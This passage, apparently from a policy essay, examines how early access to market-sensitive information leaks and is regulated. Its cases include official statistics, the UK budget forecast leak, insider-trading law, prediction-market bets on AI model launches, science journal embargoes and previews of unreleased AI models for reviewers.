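One way to do that is to collect private data. Kurov and colleagues tested three datasets that only some investors could see when they were new. A daily index of online prices helped to predict surprises in the consumer price report, while indices of investor confidence and house prices predicted nothing. But prices didn't drift before the consumer price report, so the one dataset that worked can't explain any of the nine cases where they did. Traders keep their best data secret, which makes this explanation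 hard to rule out.

Better use of public forecasts looks like a less likely explanation for the drift. The economists tried to predict each surprise by giving more weight to forecasters with good records. This helped for five of the 20 announcements, but prices had drifted before only one of those five. They also tested whether uninformed traders could copy the early price movements, and found that the first half of the drift did not predict the second half.

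The American drift was negligible from 2003 to 2007, although lock-ups already existed. Traders may have acquired better data and faster computers after that, or the financial crisis may have made economic news more valuable. The British result is therefore the best evidence that official figures leak, but drift may not always have the same cause.

### Why the lock-ups ended

The Labor Department abolished its lock-ups in May 2020, mainly because they were unfair even when everyone obeyed the rules. News services could send the figures to high-speed traders at the moment of release, while most people had to wait for the department's slower website.

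Getting economic data a second or two early is very valuable to traders who use computers. Thomson Reuters used to give some paying clients the University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index two seconds before its wider release, and prices fully adjusted to the news in about 200 milliseconds, well before other investors received it. Regulation Fair Disclosure already barred American companies from tipping off favoured investors, but it did not cover a university survey. Thomson Reuters suspended the practice in July 2013 after an investigation by New York's attorney general.

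Britain ended press lock-ups for ONS data in March 2020, when the ONS moved its market-sensitive releases from 9:30 to 7:00 a.m. This gives journalists and investors some time to read the figures before the London stock market opens. It seems a good solution for statistics, though currency traders work around the clock.

### Britain's budget forecast, November 2025

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces independent forecasts of Britain's economy and public finances. On 26 November 2025 it was due to publish its latest forecast after the Chancellor, the finance minister, had presented the Budget to Parliament. But anyone could download the document, which also revealed what was in the Budget, almost an hour before she began to speak.

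The OBR's web developer had uploaded the file to what everyone involved thought was a private draft area. But a minister told Parliament that two configuration errors had disabled the website's safeguards (Parallel Parliament, *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts Debate*, 2025). The OBR also had not used a password or a random web address. According to the BBC, journalists could guess the address because it followed the same pattern as those of earlier forecasts.

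*Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), an investigation by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found 534 requests to the file's web address before the file was uploaded, starting at 15:22 the previous afternoon. Of these, 520 shared the same unusual browser signature and mostly came every 60 to 90 seconds, so a program was almost certainly making them. One of the IP addresses behind those 520 requests got the file at 11:35.

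Reuters published its first headline six minutes later, after only 13 successful downloads. The Stack reports that the news immediately pushed up the price of UK government bonds. Anyone who had the file during those six minutes could have traded ahead of the market. The investigators studied web logs, not trades, so they couldn't tell whether anybody did. They found no evidence of hostile hacking or collusion.

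The OBR then had trouble withdrawing the document. It switched on password protection at about 12:01, but a separate company's servers around the world had already stored copies and kept serving them. The OBR's first inquiry counted 43 downloads, but the NCSC, using fuller logs, found at least 24,701. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned over the failure, according to City AM's *Budget documents accessed thousands of times before release*.

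The same fault had exposed the previous forecast in March, and nobody in charge had noticed. HM Treasury's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026) reports that people opened that document early 16 times. Reuters has said it was one of those with early access, and it sent out alerts while the Chancellor was still speaking. The Treasury found no sign that its own staff, the OBR or other news organisations had spotted the alerts. If officials can miss a leak that a news agency publishes, they are unlikely to notice one that a trader keeps quiet. Nobody can check whether earlier forecasts leaked too, because the logs went back only 12 months.

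The Treasury's review also covers a more traditional leak, which led the Financial Times to report on 13 November 2025 that the government had dropped a plan to raise income tax rates. Officials already used named lists to restrict access to the most sensitive Budget information. Investigators interviewed more than sixty people but never found the source.

To prevent a repeat, the OBR now publishes its market-sensitive forecasts on GOV.UK, the government's main website, under interim arrangements described in its *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication error* (2026). Like the exposure of Anthropic's draft about Mythos, this leak came from a publishing tool, and a shorter list of recipients would not have prevented it.

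### President Trump's jobs chart, January 2026

At 8:20 p.m. on 8 January 2026, President Trump posted a chart on Truth Social showing that the private sector had added 654,000 jobs "since January". The total matched figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not publish until 8:30 the next morning, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Posted Unpublished Jobs Data Early on Social Media* (2026).

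A White House official confirmed that Trump had posted the chart after a briefing on the new figures and called the disclosure "inadvertent", according to CBS News' *Trump posted some U.S. jobs data*. Trump told reporters, "When people give me things, I post them." Fortune (2026) noted that White House budget office policy bars executive branch officials from commenting on such figures until 30 minutes after publication. The White House said it was reviewing its procedures.

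White House economic officials get the jobs report on the Thursday afternoon before publication, sign confidentiality agreements and write a summary for the president. Both American trading studies covered years when officials saw the report early, and neither found signs that anyone traded on it before publication. This suggests that a government can usually show sensitive figures to a few people for most of a day without traders getting them.

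Trump's post didn't visibly move markets either. Adam Crisafulli, who runs the investment adviser Vital Knowledge, pointed out that the chart was incomplete and left out the unemployment rate. It also wasn't clear until Friday morning that the chart included December's data. But a careful reader could have estimated December's figure by comparing the chart with the totals already published, and would have had about twelve hours to trade on it.

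People who disclose such figures early can be fined or imprisoned. But Erica Groshen, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, told CBS News that those responsible for earlier breaches had typically received light punishments.

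## Who may trade on early knowledge of a model?

Someone who learns that a strong new model is coming could trade shares before the news gets out, much as some traders seem to have done with British retail sales figures. In the US, the legality of this depends mainly on whether the person broke a promise or duty to the information's owner. The rules are stricter in Europe and much less settled in prediction markets, where people can bet directly on a release date.

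### Breach of duty

The main American rule against insider trading, Rule 10b-5, bans fraud in connection with buying or selling securities and doesn't mention insiders. Courts have decided case by case how it applies to them, so its limits aren't always clear. Broadly, a person breaks the rule by trading on material non-public information in breach of a duty. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. For something that may not happen, such as a launch, courts consider both how likely it is and how much it would matter.

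Employees owe a duty to their own company's shareholders. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court confirmed that outsiders can also commit insider trading. O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client was planning a takeover. He bought shares and options in the target company and made more than $4.3 million. He owed no duty to the target's shareholders, but he deceived his own firm and its client by secretly trading on their information. Lawyers call this misappropriation, and it's the theory most likely to apply to people with early access to a model.

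Trading on early knowledge is usually an offence only if it breaches a duty. Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* gives the example of someone who overhears bankers discussing a deal in a restaurant, who has made no promise and can generally trade. But if one of the bankers tips off a friend as a favour, and the friend understands what is going on, both can be liable. Government officials who test models have a duty under the STOCK Act of 2012, which bars federal employees from using what they learn at work for private profit.

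### Regulation Fair Disclosure

Regulation Fair Disclosure (Reg FD), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2000, restricts what companies tell favoured investors. Before then, companies often briefed analysts and fund managers privately. Now a company that deliberately gives such people material information must publish it at the same time. If an executive discloses it by accident, the company must publish it promptly, usually within 24 hours.

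Reg FD binds companies that file public reports with the SEC, but not most foreign ones. It covers what senior officials, and staff who regularly deal with investors, tell brokers, investment advisers, fund managers and shareholders who are likely to trade. Companies can still talk privately to journalists, government agencies and ordinary customers. They can also tell an investor a secret if the investor expressly agrees, even orally, to keep it confidential.

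Most early access to AI models therefore falls outside Reg FD. A shop or law firm testing a model isn't the kind of investor the rule covers, and has probably signed an NDA anyway.

### Did equal disclosure work?

Analysts seem to have lost much of their privileged access. Gintschel and Markov (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD*, measured how far share prices moved when analysts published forecasts and recommendations. The average movement was 28% smaller after the rule took effect, as one would expect if analysts had fewer private facts to pass on.

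In *Sell-Side School Ties* (2010), Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy studied analysts who had attended the same university as a senior manager of the company they covered. Before Reg FD, these analysts' buy recommendations beat other analysts' by more than 8 percentage points a year. Afterwards the advantage almost disappeared in the US. It survived in Britain, which had not changed its disclosure rules then, so a worldwide change in markets probably does not explain the US decline.

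The rule's effect on the quality of information is less clear. *Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment* (Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang, 2003) found that companies published more forecasts and that the accuracy of analysts' forecasts didn't reliably change. But *Who Is Afraid of Reg FD?* (Agrawal, Chadha and Chen, 2006) found that analysts' forecasts became less accurate. The rule took effect while the dot-com boom was collapsing, so it's hard to attribute either result to the rule alone.

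Regulation Fair Disclosure may have hurt small companies. Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2007) reported in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital* that small companies lost on average 17% of the analysts following them, while large ones gained 7%. Raising money also became more expensive for the small companies. Apparently some of the information they used to give analysts privately no longer reached investors.

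Private meetings with managers remain legal and still seem to be useful to investors. *What Are We Meeting For?* (Solomon and Soltes, 2015) studied one listed company's records of such meetings and found that investors who attended made better-informed trades. An investor can learn from a manager's tone, or from several small facts that aren't material on their own.

### Insider lists and market soundings in Europe

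The EU's Market Abuse Regulation doesn't require a breach of duty. It has applied since 2016, and Britain largely kept it after Brexit. Inside information must be precise and unpublished, must concern a company or its securities at least indirectly, and must be likely to move the price significantly. Anyone who has such information, including the person in the restaurant, is barred from trading on it if they know, or should know, that it is inside information.

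Listed companies must keep insider lists, which record who has inside information, why they have it and when they got it. The people on the list acknowledge their duties in writing, and the company keeps the list for at least five years. An AI developer could keep a similar list for each unreleased model and include staff at partner firms. The list wouldn't stop anyone from trading, but investigators could compare the names with brokers' records.

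A market sounding is a legal way to tell investors a secret. A company that wants to sell new shares, for example, may ask a few funds beforehand how many they would buy and at what price. Before revealing anything, the company or its bank asks each fund whether it agrees to receive inside information, and warns that a fund that agrees must keep the secret and not trade. A fund that wants to stay free to trade can decline. The company keeps a record of the conversation and tells the fund when the information is no longer inside information.

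Developers could usefully copy the procedure for market soundings, though an AI preview isn't a market sounding itself, since the developer isn't testing demand for a share sale. An ordinary NDA may not cover trading, and a tester who signed one with no end date may not know when it becomes safe to buy shares in the companies affected.

### An engineer buys options

Suppose an engineer works for a company that is testing an unreleased model, and she becomes convinced that the model will replace most of what a listed competitor sells. The competitor's shares cost $100. She spends $10,000 on put options, which let her sell 10,000 shares at $95 each during the next month. If the launch drives the price down to $88, her options are worth $7 a share, or $70,000. If the price stays above $95, she loses her $10,000.

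The information isn't public, and she has it only because her employer trusted her with it. If her contract forbids her to use confidential information for personal gain, she has broken a promise by trading. Reg FD doesn't apply, because she isn't speaking for a listed company. If the competitor's shares trade in the EU and the information is precise and important enough to move the price, she has broken the law there, whether or not she breached a duty to anyone.

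It is less clear whether her information is material. Cybersecurity shares fell after the exposure of Anthropic's draft about Mythos, so investors evidently can care about an unreleased model. But an engineer's hunch is weaker evidence than a test in which the model does the competitor's main job. Her own trade could be used as evidence that her information was material. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur*, a 1968 case about a mining company, the judges treated insiders' purchases of shares and short-term options as a sign that they thought their news was important.

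Prosecutors may also have trouble relying on the NDA. The SEC says that agreeing to keep information confidential creates the necessary duty. However, when it sued the investor Mark Cuban, a judge ruled in 2009 that he would also have had to agree not to trade. An appeals court set that ruling aside without settling the question, and a jury cleared Cuban in 2013. A developer could avoid the problem by banning trading in its NDA.

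The engineer could also argue that none of the secrets belonged to the competitor. In a similar case, Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned in 2016 that Pfizer was about to buy it. Within minutes he bought options on Incyte, a comparable company, and made about $107,000 when its shares rose on the news. In 2024 a jury found him liable for what lawyers call shadow trading. But Medivation's policy had explicitly barred staff from using its secrets to trade in other listed companies, so an engineer whose employer has a narrower policy would have a better defence.

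Early access creates a similar risk for partners that trade shares as a business. JPMorganChase, for example, was in the first Glasswing group. Banks have long used internal barriers to keep confidential information away from their traders, and would need them here too.

### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press. Insider-trading law already covered its shares when they were private, but few testers could have bought any. Now anyone with a brokerage account can. If the engineer learned that the next Claude model was unusually good or had failed its safety tests, she could buy or sell Anthropic's own shares. The shadow-trading defence wouldn't help her, because her information would be about the company whose shares she was trading.

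Reg FD also applies to Anthropic now. If a senior executive privately tells a fund manager how well an unreleased model performs, and the information is material, Anthropic has to publish it unless the manager has agreed to confidentiality. Previews for ordinary customers can continue. Anthropic needs to take more care with reviewers, because some also manage money or own shares. An employee who leaks without permission doesn't put Anthropic in breach of Reg FD, since he isn't acting on the company's behalf.

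None of this makes staged access impractical. Google has been listed since 2004 and still gives outsiders early access to its models.

### Bets on OpenAI's launches

Knowing only a model's release date may not be worth much in the stock market, but people can bet on the date directly in prediction markets such as Polymarket. A contract there pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 20 cents implies roughly a 20% chance.

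In December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, The Information reported.

Traders bet much more money on the launch of OpenAI's web browser earlier that year. In the 40 hours before the launch, 13 new wallets staked $309,486 on the right outcome, an average of about $24,000 each. A wallet is an account on the blockchain that records Polymarket's trades. Anyone can see what it does, but not who owns it. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which reproduces a report from Wired, attributes the figures to the data firm Unusual Whales.

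The firm flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023. Its criteria included the age of each account, its trading history and the size of the bet. Some of the bets were on the release dates of Sora and GPT-5. In another, placed two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return. The bet made over $16,000, and the wallet was never used to bet again.

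OpenAI's investigation is better evidence of insider betting. Early in 2026 Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told staff that the company had fired an employee who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI hasn't named the employee or described the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the 77 positions were the employee's.

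### What the betting patterns prove

Somebody was confident enough to risk a lot of money shortly before being proved right, but the wallets are weaker evidence of a leak than they look. All 13 browser bets were on the same launch, so they could only win or lose together. If the market had put the chance of that launch at 20%, thirteen people betting on it without inside information would all have won one time in five. One person can also own several wallets.

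Some traders simply copy others. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit, found 152 wallets that won 97.2% of the time and made $8 million, mainly on military events. Its co-founder David Szakonyi cautioned that big traders and bots often copy unusual bets, according to Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026). The win rate is also less remarkable because the group selected wallets partly for having won a long-shot bet.

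A win rate means little unless we also know the price of the bets. Dubach reports that Polysights, a tool that looks for insiders, flagged trades that won about 85% of the time. That would be impressive for bets bought at 30 cents but ordinary at 85 cents. A good test would include every large bet by a new wallet before an expected AI launch, including the losing ones. If these bets cost 30 cents on average and won 60% of the time over dozens of launches, luck would be a poor explanation.

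Even then, the bettors might not be insiders. For example, someone who saw the unreleased models in OpenAI's Codex menu in April 2026 could have placed a well-informed bet without breaking any promise. If there was a leak, it could also have come from a tester, a cloud provider or a launch partner.

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, said it was "cool" that the site gives people a financial incentive to divulge information, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Insiders probably make the odds more accurate at first, but somebody has to take the other side of their bets. Dubach cites the economist Eric Zitzewitz, who argues that prediction markets need plenty of uninformed investors, and those people may leave if they keep losing to insiders. Insider trading also reveals the developer's launch date to competitors through the odds.

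### Charges and new rules in 2026

In May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, with using confidential search data to bet on Google's annual list of popular searches. They allege that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made about $1.2 million. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* says that the internal tool he used carried a "Google Confidential" banner and that he had certified that he understood the company's confidentiality policies. Dubach writes that the account used for these bets, AlphaRaccoon, had earlier made over $150,000 by predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0.

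In September, Spagnuolo asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), his lawyers argue that the information had no commercial value to Google and that the US has no authority over a foreigner betting on a foreign platform. They also argue that his bets weren't "swaps", a type of financial contract that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates.

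The argument about commercial value would probably be weaker for an AI launch. According to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), prosecutors say Google kept the search results secret because early disclosure could reduce media interest and the value of a coordinated launch. A model's release date is also valuable to competitors.

The CFTC has a rule modelled on Rule 10b-5 that bans trading on information taken in breach of a duty, but its power over these bets depends on whether courts classify them as swaps. The same dispute has come up in the case of Gannon Van Dyke, a US soldier accused of betting on the removal of Venezuela's president after helping to plan the raid that captured him. *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that prosecutors argue his bets were "inherently economic" and would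 count as swaps even under an appeals court's narrower test. In October the judge was still considering whether the bets amounted to insider trading, according to *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (Fisher, 2026). He had set the trial for December. Prosecutors also charged Spagnuolo with wire fraud, which doesn't depend on the definition of a swap.

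*KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a closer parallel to an engineer at a partner firm. Auditors, like launch partners, learn other companies' secrets because those companies need their help.

New rules have so far done little about insider bets on AI launches. The CFTC proposed a rule in June 2026, but it mainly concerns which types of contract a registered market may offer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). PYMNTS reports that Kalshi, Polymarket's main American rival, already bans insider trading and plans to make some users disclose their employers. Disclosure could expose an OpenAI engineer betting on OpenAI, but it would be less useful against a tester at one of OpenAI's customers. Polymarket's international site has let people bet without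 proving who they are.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies didn't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

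Markets reacted before the companies made any joint statement. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography to prove who owns each coin, fell by more than 5.5% within four and a half hours, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Unusual security alert sends crypto plunging*. It dropped as low as $50,926 the next day, when it was down about 13% (Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026)). By early on 5 December it was below $41,000, about half its price on 4 November (Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026)).

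These figures imply that bitcoin cost roughly $60,000 just before the warning and $82,000 a month earlier, so about half of the fall came before the news. A leak could explain the early fall, but so could more innocent causes. Bitcoin had been falling since its peak the previous year. Anthropic had also published separate research on post-quantum cryptography a few days before the warning, which made some investors nervous. However, *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) cites the exchange Coinbase's view that this research did not break Bitcoin. There is no public evidence that anyone traded on the secret findings.

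Anyone who did know early could have made a lot of money by trading security stocks as well as bitcoin. CrowdStrike finished up 13.5% and Palo Alto Networks 14% after the warning, according to The Standard's *Bitcoin slides after encryption alert, Nvidia dips as CEO grilled*. Both had fallen in the spring on news of Mythos. An insider who expected them to fall again when AI got better at breaking security, and bet against them in December, would have lost heavily.

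Reg FD didn't require Anthropic to tell investors when it told the government, because the rule doesn't cover officials who receive a security report. But the staff and officials who knew had duties of confidentiality, and US commodities law also bans trading bitcoin on misappropriated information. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the companies have since restricted access to the research. This also reduces the number of people who could trade on what remains secret.

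## What does the embargo in science journalism achieve, and at what price?

Science journals show new research to thousands of reporters before publication, and almost all of the reporters keep it secret until the agreed time. Supporters say this gives reporters time to get complicated stories right. Critics think it gives journals too much control over the news, and some institutions have used embargoes to stop reporters from consulting independent experts. Developers who show unreleased AI models to reviewers face similar choices but publish much less about their terms.

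### How a journal embargo works

Many journals and universities distribute their embargoed material through EurekAlert!, a website run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Only working journalists can see all of it, and press officers see only what comes from their own institution. Each journalist first has to register for a personal account and can't share it, even with colleagues in the same newsroom. AAAS has the final say on who gets an account.

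Registered reporters then receive advance copies of papers, with the authors' contact details and a release time. The journal or conference organiser usually sets that time, according to EurekAlert! (2018). PLOS's *Embargo Policy*, for example, sets it at 2 p.m. Eastern time on the day of publication. Until then, reporters can interview the authors and show the paper to outside experts who agree to keep it secret. All the reporters can publish at the release time.

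Reporters can lose access for publishing early, even by accident. Philipp Hummel, an editor at the German newspaper Die Welt, had used EurekAlert! for six years when he pressed "publish" too soon in July 2016. He told Vence, in *Q&A*, that AAAS had put him on 90 days' "parole" instead of blocking him immediately.

### The Ingelfinger rule

An embargo binds reporters but does not stop a scientist from telling a newspaper about her results months before publication. Journals discourage that with the Ingelfinger rule, under which they refuse work that has already appeared elsewhere. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary*, Franz Ingelfinger, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, set out the rule in 1969. Many other medical journals later adopted it. The rule covers results reported in the media as well as in other journals, but Resnik's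 *Electronic Preprints and the Ingelfinger Rule* notes exceptions such as abstracts and posters at scientific meetings.

Ingelfinger's successor, Arnold Relman, treated the rule and the embargo as separate policies. In *More on the Ingelfinger rule* (1988), he wrote that both mainly served the journal's readers, doctors and medical researchers, though he thought the public benefited too.

The embargo and the Ingelfinger rule make each other easier to keep. Suppose a journal sends reporters a drug trial on Friday, for release on Wednesday. If the author describes her results to a newspaper that never agreed to the embargo, the newspaper can publish on Saturday, scooping the reporters who kept their promise. The Ingelfinger rule gives her a strong reason to refuse. The embargo lets her talk safely to reporters who have agreed to it, because their stories won't appear before her article.

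Supporters of the Ingelfinger rule argue that results released before peer review may be wrong, while critics say the rule restricts the flow of information (Altman, 1996, *The Ingelfinger rule, embargoes, and journal peer review*). Both sides are probably right. The rule also protects the journal's interest in publishing the news first.

### Do embargoes make reporting more accurate?

Journalists were the first to ask for embargoes. *How the FDA Manipulates the Media*, Charles Seife's article in Scientific American, traces the practice to the 1920s. Vincent Kiernan, a science journalist who wrote a book on embargoes, told Seife that scientists "had to be convinced to go along". Embargoes let reporters spend longer on a story without worrying that a rival will publish first, and they let small newspapers publish at the same time as large ones.

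Kiernan nevertheless wants to abolish embargoes. In an essay for the American Physical Society, he accepts that most science and medical journalists think embargoes improve accuracy, but points out that other reporters cover Supreme Court rulings and tax bills without them. He also doubts that reporters use all the extra time, since they are usually working on other stories. An editor at *Nature* conceded that most stories don't take even three days to write. The comparison with court reporting is only partly convincing, because a court reporter may have followed a case for months, while a science reporter may never have heard of a study before the paper arrives.

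Research on press releases gives some indirect evidence. A study described by Medical Xpress (2012) compared 100 medical journal articles with 68 press releases and a sample of the 759 newspaper stories about them, checking whether each text gave the basic facts, put numbers on the main result, and mentioned harms and limitations. Better press releases tended to go with better newspaper stories. The same pattern appears in 996 press releases from universities and journals and 1,250 related news stories. When a release included caveats, the odds that the news included them were more than nine times as high, and coverage was no less likely.

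Reporters presumably wrote many of these stories under embargo, so extra time doesn't reliably stop them from repeating a press release's mistakes. But the researchers did not compare embargoed stories with unembargoed ones. Without embargoes, hurried reporters might have relied on the press releases even more. Journals could probably improve coverage more easily by writing better press releases than by giving reporters another day.

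### What Kiernan and Oransky object to

Kiernan's main complaint is that embargoes let journals decide what counts as news. Editors like a story that is new today, and journals supply dozens every week on a predictable schedule. A reporter who keeps up with them has little time to investigate fraud, mistreatment of research subjects or failed studies. Readers get the impression that each new paper is a breakthrough, and hear much less about later studies that weaken it. He would let scientists and reporters discuss a paper as soon as it passes peer review.

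Ivan Oransky, who founded the blog Embargo Watch, at first concentrated on embargoes that didn't serve the purpose journals gave for them. Oransky (2011) asks how an embargo of less than a day is supposed to improve accuracy. One medical journal gave reporters less than an hour. The American Astronomical Society posted conference abstracts publicly online but threatened to punish reporters who wrote about them. Some journals also kept embargoes in place after inaccurate stories had appeared, so reporters who had the paper couldn't correct them. By 2016 he was arguing against embargoes more generally. NASW (2016) quotes his view that the urge to publish the minute a study comes out "warps the public's understanding of how science works".

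Reporters who depend on advance copies are also easier to punish. In 2002 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* blacklisted Pat Anstett for a story about a forthcoming study that she had found through her own reporting, according to Embargo Watch's *We asked them to honor our embargo, but they chose not to*. ASTRO, a society of radiation oncologists, applies its 2026 conference embargo to abstracts even if a reporter gets the information from another source. Reporters who break the embargo may lose their conference credentials. This goes well beyond the usual arrangement, in which reporters agree to keep information secret in exchange for early access to it.

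Embargoes don't always put reporters on equal terms either. In January 2016 the California Institute of Technology gave about a dozen reporters early access to evidence for a ninth planet. Pallab Ghosh of the BBC complained that other reporters on deadline had no chance to question the researchers or digest the paper. KevinMD (2011) describes a public relations firm that would send slides and journal proofs only to reporters who first sat through its briefing.

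Some reporters who know these problems still want embargoes. A science blogger at Discover supports them on balance but complains that papers are often not online when the embargo ends, so readers can't check the story against the study.

### The FDA's close-hold embargoes

Under a close-hold embargo, reporters get information early only if they promise not to seek outside comment before the release time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried this in January 2011 when it announced new rules on medical devices. The Association of Health Care Journalists (AHCJ) protested, and in June the agency published a policy that let reporters show embargoed material to outsiders who agreed to keep it secret.

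Seife used freedom of information requests to show that the FDA had broken its own policy by 2014. A January 2014 planning document for a public health advertising campaign proposed a close-hold briefing for selected reporters and called it "an opportunity to shape the news stories". Most of the invited outlets then covered the campaign without independent comment.

The FDA did it again in April 2014, inviting more than a dozen news organisations to a briefing the day before it was due to announce controversial rules on electronic cigarettes. National Public Radio objected to the ban on outside comment but attended. Fox News and the *National Journal* were not invited. When a *National Journal* reporter asked when the rules would come out, a press officer replied that the agency "can't speculate", though the press office already knew the date.

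A couple of hours after the briefing, FDA officials heard that a reporter had tried to arrange a post-embargo interview with a member of Congress. The reporter had probably revealed nothing important, but the agency warned everyone who had attended that it would exclude violators from future briefings.

The first Associated Press story quoted two FDA officials and nobody else. Its readers would hardly have known that tobacco companies generally disliked the rules, or that many anti-smoking campaigners thought them far too weak. *The New York Times* was the only outlet to tell readers about the ban on outside comment. An FDA press official complained to the paper's reporter about the "swipe", and the reporter apologised.

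A close-hold embargo can also hide a mistake in the science. In 2014 the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics told roughly a dozen reporters that researchers had detected signs of gravitational waves from the early universe. Reporters could consult only scientists who had already seen the papers, and the centre's list of these scientists included theorists but no experimentalists. The signal turned out to come from cosmic dust. An experimentalist might have spotted the problem, though not necessarily before the embargo ended.

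The FDA defended its practice as a way to give reporters early access to complicated news. An ordinary embargo does that just as well, so the ban on outside comment seems to have served mainly to control the coverage. Seife points out that reporters share the blame, because they could have refused the briefing and published a few hours later.

In January 2017 the agency again told its press staff never to use close-hold embargoes, according to AHCJ (2017). The agency had ignored the same rule before, so its decision to train new press officers on the rule may matter more than the rule itself.

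### The EurekAlert! breach of 2016

On 9 September 2016 an attacker stole usernames and passwords from EurekAlert!. Two days later someone on Twitter offered embargoed material to Hummel, who was still on parole for his accidental breach, and he warned AAAS. While AAAS was preparing to reset everyone's passwords, the attacker published an embargoed press release, so AAAS took the whole site offline, according to the notice reproduced in *EurekAlert! goes offline following attack* (Dissent, 2016).

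SC Magazine's *EurekAlert news service attacked* reports that a total of two releases came out early. Science|Business' *Leading science news service compromised by cyberattack* (2016) adds that EurekAlert served 12,000 accredited journalists and that its restricted pages were still offline on 21 September. The attacker claimed not to care about the embargo debate.

The damage was small, but hundreds of institutions had trusted one website with their unpublished news, so a single intruder could have released much more. Honest users had caused far less trouble. Thousands of journalists can usually keep these secrets because they wait only a few days, they know exactly when they can publish, and most papers are worth little to anyone else in the meantime.

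### Cancer research and share prices

Some medical results are worth a lot of money before publication. The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) used to send its members a confidential book of abstracts, short summaries of new studies, a few weeks before its annual meeting. In May 2007 the book went to about 24,000 doctors. Within days ImClone's shares fell more than 9% and Regeneron's almost 15%, while Onyx's rose almost 10%, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Patient Care's *ASCO Abstract Book May Covertly Reach Wall Street Insiders*.

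These price moves could have had other causes, but several investors told the newspaper that they had obtained abstracts, and some admitted trading on them. They thought they were free to do so because they got the abstracts from third parties and had never agreed to the embargo. ASCO replied that it served "its members, doctors and cancer patients, not Wall Street", that its rules banned such trading, and that members needed the book to plan their visits.

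A year after defending the practice, ASCO abandoned it. On the evening of 15 May 2008, about two weeks before the meeting, it put thousands of abstracts online for everyone. OncLive's *ASCO Policy Change Creates Massive Avalanche of Pre-Meeting Data* (2008) presents this as an attempt to make access fairer after critics complained that well-connected investors were getting the data first. That account and the timing make it very likely that trading led to the change.

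In *Mass of cancer research put online* (Babin, 2008), Jay Markowitz, an analyst at the investment firm T. Rowe Price, said that a warning on a piece of paper could hardly control 25,000 people. Kevin Schulman, a professor at Duke University, objected to the new system because the abstracts contained only partial results and would encourage speculation. He wanted ASCO to release the studies only at the meeting.

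*Abstracts Go Public, Stocks Keep Hopping Ahead of ASCO* (Boggs, 2010) describes investors still betting before the meeting two years later, but by then they could all read the same abstracts. In 2024 ASCO was still releasing its regular abstracts to everyone at once. It held back late-breaking abstracts, which contain the newest results, until the day they were presented. For the results investors are most likely to care about, this is close to what Schulman wanted.

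### Reviewers who get AI models early

AI developers also give reviewers time to prepare, but their agreements are rarely public. The programmer Simon Willison has given one of the clearest accounts. OpenAI invited him and four other developers to its headquarters about two weeks before it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Willison (2025) writes in *Previewing GPT-5* that he had to sign an NDA and a video release waiver, and that OpenAI paid the group to try the model for a couple of hours while a professional crew filmed them. OpenAI also invited Theo Browne, who makes popular videos about programming.

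Willison's description of the event doesn't give the NDA's terms, so readers can't tell whether it limited criticism. He could evidently express some reservations, since Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025) counts him among the early users who praised the model "with caveats". Matt Shumer's lukewarm early review of GPT-5.6 also suggests that reviewers can criticise a model. But a reviewer who wants another invitation has a reason to be polite, even if the contract allows criticism.

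The payment is a bigger departure from science journalism, where a reporter who took money from a journal to read its latest paper would have trouble claiming independence. Willison told his readers about the payment. After another preview, at Microsoft, he disclosed that the company had covered his flight, hotel and some dinners but had not paid for his time (Willison, 2025). Readers can use these details to judge his praise for themselves, which they can't do if a reviewer mentions only "early access".

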